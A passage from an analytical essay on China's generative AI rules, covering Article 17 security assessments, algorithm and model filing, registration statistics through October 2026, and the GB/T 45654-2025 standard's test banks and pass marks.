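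This reply works well for accuracy but poorly for forbidden political content, because Article 4 makes no allowance there for effort or type of service. A provider whose travel chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum has to work on accuracy, but if the chatbot produces one sentence inciting separatism, the provider has broken the rule, however good its filters were.

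## Security assessment and filing

Providers can carry out most of their duties under the Interim Measures without first submitting their work for review. Article 17 adds official scrutiny for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms. They must update the filing when its details change and cancel it when the service ends.

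### Which services Article 17 reaches

The test comes from 2018 provisions on security assessments for internet services. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru quote the definition in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide for the law firm Guantao. The first half of the definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and any service that includes such a function. The second half covers other services that give the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilise people to do particular things.

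Most of the items on that list let one person reach many others. A chatbot that answers a single user in private doesn't obviously do this, although "information sharing" is vague enough to cover it. Wang and Yang say that, in their experience, the test is fairly broad and may apply to any service that provides information to the public. Lawyers have reason to be cautious here, since a client that files unnecessarily loses only time and money. But if Wang and Yang are right, even the travel planner that Abiri and Huang thought might fall outside the rules could need an assessment.

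The April draft had no such test. Anyone using generative AI to serve the public had to apply to the CAC for a security assessment beforehand, under the 2018 provisions, and file the algorithm. In July the drafters limited both duties to services with opinion or mobilisation capacity, and deleted the word "before" and the name of the 2018 provisions. On paper, other public services were now exempt, and nothing in Article 17 expressly stopped a provider from launching before it had completed the assessment and filing. But a broad reading of the test covers many of the services that seemed exempt, and since August 2023 the authorities have in practice largely required providers to complete both steps before launch.

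### The procedures

Article 17 names two procedures, and the authorities have developed two more.

| Procedure | Who submits | Who reviews | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The provider | Internet regulators and police under the 2018 provisions; internet regulators in model filing | Before launch | Published rules, with newer methods from a technical standard |
| Algorithm filing | The provider, and sometimes its technology supplier | CAC offices | Within ten working days after launch | The 2022 rules |
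| Model filing | The provider, through the provincial office | The provincial office, then the national CAC | Before launch | Administrative practice |
| Registration | A company whose app calls a filed model | The local office | Apparently before launch | Administrative practice |

Under the 2018 provisions, a provider assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. The internet regulator and the police review the written report and can demand a new assessment or visit the company. Those provisions suit a forum better than a language model because they mainly cover matters such as user records and the handling of posts. The July text no longer mentions them, which left the authorities room to develop a different assessment for generative AI.

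Algorithm filing is the best-defined step. A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, quotes the rule that a provider must file online within ten working days after starting its service. The provider enters its name, the service's form and field of application, and the type of algorithm. It attaches a self-assessment report, the information it proposes to publish, a signed commitment and an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security. If the papers are complete, officials have thirty working days to issue a filing number.

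Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview for Han Kun, that the deep synthesis provisions require both service providers and technical supporters to file when the test applies. A firm that supplies voice-cloning technology to a video app may therefore have to file even if it has no users of its own.

The Guangzhou guide describes model filing as filing for a generative AI service to "go online" (上线备案). The provider applies to the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application up to the national CAC. The application usually includes a security assessment report, the service agreement, the data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. When a service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number.

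Registration is a lighter procedure for products built on a model that has already been filed. A start-up that trains its own model for a public travel chatbot would need the national filing, while one that connects its chatbot to a filed model would register with the local office. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an app that is already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or launch number, either prominently or on its product page.

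No article of the Measures mentions model filing or registration. The CAC's announcement bases both on the "requirements" of the Measures. The Guangzhou guide cites Article 17, but the sentence it quotes covers only security assessment and algorithm filing. The best legal argument for model filing is that the authorities use it to carry out the security assessment. This is plausible, but it means the most demanding step for a chatbot company has the weakest basis in published law.

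### Notification or permission

In Chinese administrative law, filing (备案) is supposed to inform the authorities. Wang Youhai, in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), argues that it imposes a duty to act and gives regulators information without prohibiting the activity. A licence (许可) lifts a prohibition, so an applicant has to wait for it. Wang also warns that agencies in practice run "filing-type licences", which are called filings but have the effect of licences. By Wang's count, about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations involve filing, yet clear rules on what it is and how it works are lacking.

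The text of the Measures supports reading the requirement as notification rather than licensing. Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any licences prescribed by laws or administrative regulations, so the drafters evidently distinguished the two. They also had little choice, because the Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry create a new licence by departmental rule. The CAC would have needed a higher law to call its review a licence.

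Companies' behaviour, however, suggests that filing worked as a form of approval. The first eight providers to complete filing all opened their models in late August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. If filing had meant only notification, each could have launched when it was ready and sent in its papers afterwards. Asian Legal Business called these models the first batch to "pass" filing and, in English, described them as "approved for registration", wording that implies more than notification. The timing doesn't prove that an earlier launch would have been illegal, but eight competitors are unlikely to have all waited unless they believed they needed clearance. Angela Zhang's description of the assessment as in effect a licence therefore fits what companies did better than the wording of Article 17 does.

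The number of cleared services has since grown quickly. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, and that local regulators had registered 435 apps or functions by the end of that year. By 31 August 2026, the totals had reached 1,112 filed services and 731 registered apps or functions, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest official count, from the Cyberspace Administration of China, is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one "anthropomorphic" service.

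In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed filing and 520 apps or functions completed registration. Registration, the lighter route, overtook filing, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models instead of training their own. The two routes also amount to a form of graded regulation, with the closest review reserved for the underlying model, although the authorities created this system through practice and not under the graded rules that Article 16 calls for.

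These figures include only successful applications. The CAC's announcement does not say how many applications it rejected, how many companies withdrew or how long decisions took, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it. The total of 1,245 makes it unlikely that the regulator is determined to keep generative AI off the market, but it could still be strict and make companies revise their models until they pass. Bit Wise, in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, observes that the debate over how tough China is on AI has concentrated on the text of the rules and how it changed from the draft. Model filing appears in neither the draft nor the final version, which is a good reason to look beyond both.

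The legal classification of filing matters most to a company whose filing is rejected. Wang Youhai classes filing as a type of administrative act for which the law has not yet set a standard form. Liu Tianlong disagrees about algorithm filing in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) and would treat it as a "factual" matter, roughly the receipt and recording of information, which does not determine anyone's rights. Liu's view suits a filing made after launch, but applied to model filing, it would leave a rejected company with little to challenge in court, even though the rejection kept its product off the market. Wang's view gives that company a better argument for challenging the rejection.

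Another law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, proposes confirming that officials have a duty to receive filing documents and review the procedure, and requiring them to tell applicants what is missing. It also calls for clearer review standards for different kinds of algorithm. These reforms are modest, and the fact that they were still being proposed in 2025 suggests that companies could not yet rely on them.

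### What an assessment measures

The clearest published account of the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is recommended, not mandatory (hence the "T" in its number), but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it alongside government bodies and universities, so some of the companies facing the tests helped write them. Zuo is not listed among the individual drafters.

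The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group closely follows Article 4 of the Measures and ranges from inciting subversion to spreading false and harmful information. The second covers discrimination, the third commercial violations, the fourth violations of people's rights, and the fifth inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. "Illegal and unhealthy" training data mainly means data containing any of the 29 risks in the first four groups.

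| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
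| Generated answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent free of the 31 risks |
| Generated answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

The questions come from three banks that the provider builds in advance. The bank for testing generated answers needs at least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. The other two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, need at least 500 each. The provider must update all three at least once a month. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender,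 age and health.

A text chatbot whose training data has passed can still fail on its output. In a hypothetical case, the hand check finds a listed risk in 80 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers, so 92 per cent are acceptable. The software check finds 70, so 93 per cent are acceptable. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 per cent. These three results all pass. However, it also declines 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6 per cent, perhaps because its filter blocks anything that mentions an ethnic group. The limit is 15. Since a model has to achieve every expected result under this heading, the chatbot's output is non-compliant.

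The last test limits how far a company can stay safe by having its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. If the company loosens the filter, the chatbot might answer some questions that it should refuse. The result also depends partly on which questions the assessor happens to draw. Suppose the bank holds 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model refuses exactly 25 of them, or 5 per cent. It would still fail about two times in five when the assessor draws 300.

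The standard's pass mark of 90 per cent looks lenient beside Article 4, which does not allow even one sentence inciting separatism. The mark applies to the model's raw output, so a filter may catch many of the bad answers before users see them. The questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary conversations should produce them much less often. Even so, a chatbot can pass the assessment and later break Article 4, and the standard does not excuse its provider if it does. The standard fixes the number and subjects of the questions but not their difficulty, so a provider that writes easier questions is more likely to pass.

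### What the standard adds, and whether it can be enforced

When the first eight services opened, companies had no national document on what an assessment should contain. The standard's direct forerunner, a technical document that CSET also translated, did not appear until February 2024. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, evaluated that document in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper for a Tsinghua University research centre.

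Jia accepts that the document is not binding and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. Jia considers it important because it was the first time a national body had set substantive requirements for the object, scope and criteria of an algorithm security assessment. Officials and companies could then gain experience and adjust the requirements, which they could not do while each assessment rested on unpublished expectations. The standard that followed a year later supports this argument, at least in its text. However, Jia may not be a neutral judge of the standard, which lists a Jia Kai among its drafters and Shanghai Jiao Tong University among its drafting organisations.

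CSET is more doubtful. In its introduction to the translation, it writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. It gives no examples of evasion, but the standard's rule on personal information makes the doubt reasonable. The assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data. Every sampled item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis, so a single exception means failure. If one item in a thousand lacked a legal basis, the sample would pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

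Nearly 500 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, when the standard was in force. Some may have used unusually clean data, but it seems more likely that assessors accept a broad reading of "another basis in law", like the one Zhang Xinbao proposes for public information, or that they do not apply this test strictly.

Enforcement is probably strongest before launch, when the CAC can withhold a filing number. After launch, the standard calls for a new assessment following each important update, but the provider conducts it in-house. A company that updates its model every few weeks would have to keep repeating the tests while its competitors released new versions.
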